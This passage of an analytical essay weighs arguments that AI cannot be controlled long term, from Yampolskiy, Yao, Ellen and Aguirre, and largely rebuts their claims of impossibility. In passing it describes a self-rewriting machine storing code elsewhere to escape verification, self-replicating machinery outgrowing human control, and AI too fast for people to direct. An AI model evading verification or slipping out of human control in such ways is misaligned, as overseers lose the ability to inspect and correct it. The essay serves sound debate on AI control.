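In his interview with Fridman, Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct the argument, guaranteeing safety forever would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially since a machine that rewrites itself could store some of its code elsewhere. The comparison is not very close, because a law of physics rules out perpetual motion, while Yampolskiy relies mostly on the track record of human programmers.

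Control can also have a good chance of success without being guaranteed. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, it has a 99% chance of lasting a century and about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, though it will almost certainly fail within 100,000 years. If the yearly risk falls, control may even last forever. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves each year after, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Yampolskiy would object that 2% is too much, since "there is no such thing as partial safety" when everyone could die. That is a serious reason not to build the machine, but it is a judgment about acceptable risk, and anyone who makes it accepts that control might work.

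Koçak and colleagues used language models to break such arguments into premises. They found that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures. Disputes about existential risk among the podcast's guests also came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. A proof from definitions, like Rudnick's, would therefore not address most of the disagreement between the two sides.

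Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, does claim a logical contradiction, but a narrower one. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for good behavior. Yao argues that teaching a machine those rules would require a complete set of examples, which people could produce only if they already knew all the rules. This would rule out perfect safety through machine learning only if learners could never generalize correctly beyond their examples, and they sometimes do, as when a child correctly adds numbers she was never shown.

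Yao also argues that safe systems have zero volume in the space of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But such a target can still be easy to find, like the exact middle of a ruler. A network that gives the same harmless answer to every question would be perfectly safe by Yao's definition, and engineers could easily build one, though it would be useless. Yao ends with three options, two of which would be forms of control: limiting capability, accepting some risk, or inventing new methods.

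In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a research program that aims to prove that long-term safety is impossible. "Long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice, and "safety" means that conditions on Earth stay within the range that humans need to survive. Ellen's reasoning concerns machinery that learns and makes all its own parts, so that it no longer needs people, and it does not depend on machines outwitting people.

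To control its effects on the world, such machinery would have to detect them, model them, simulate their consequences, compare the results with its goals, and correct the errors. Each step has limits, and Ellen argues that the gaps compound. If each step caught 90% of dangerous effects, all five together would catch only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Meanwhile, parts whose effects on their surroundings happened to help produce more such parts would spread. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, and chips compute best when very cold, while human bodies need something near room temperature. Ellen expects the machinery's uncontrolled effects to make the planet unlivable for people over the course of centuries.

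A commenter on the same essay objected that a powerful machine with good goals would deliberately keep the Earth habitable. Ellen answered that this assumes the control that the essay argues against. But Ellen also accepts that all control is incomplete, so the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, and the essay doesn't estimate either. Incomplete control can be enough for some purposes. For example, people can't control most of what happens inside a steelworks, but they can keep the canteen next door at a comfortable temperature.

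The program also has not produced its proof. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for volunteers that Ellen led, acknowledged that nobody had yet written the argument as a mathematical theorem. The researcher Anders Sandberg proposed starting with a toy model, in which simple functions that mix up information to different degrees represent the AI and its controls. In June 2025 Yampolskiy, Sandberg and others met at the University of Louisville for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, whose reading list still described two of the papers as forthcoming. The premises are also supposed to be "empirically sound", so a finished proof would apply to worlds like ours, not to every possible world.

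The physicist Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, uses stronger rhetoric than his argument supports. *Control Inversion* (2025) calls superintelligence on the present path "fundamentally uncontrollable". By meaningful control, Aguirre means that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries for it, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Nora has set boundaries for her machine and can shut it down, but she doesn't understand it, so she lacks meaningful control in his sense.

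One of Aguirre's arguments is that control puts people in conflict with something faster and more capable, and that they will lose regardless of the constraints they impose at the start. This is close to the capability premise. Another argument applies even to a machine that shares our goals. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of his company's speed. A year of the company's work would feel to him like about a week, and he could hardly follow it, let alone direct it. He could still shut the company down, but that might wreck whatever had come to depend on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that control can become difficult long before shutdown becomes impossible, because people have to find the dangerous process and stop it while keeping essential services running.

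Aguirre's third argument is that competition pushes companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI and to neglect safeguards. This supports a forecast of how companies will behave, though he accepts that they could in principle act differently. He writes that a route to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist" if developers used formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded capability gradually. He thinks this would require them to reverse nearly all their current priorities.
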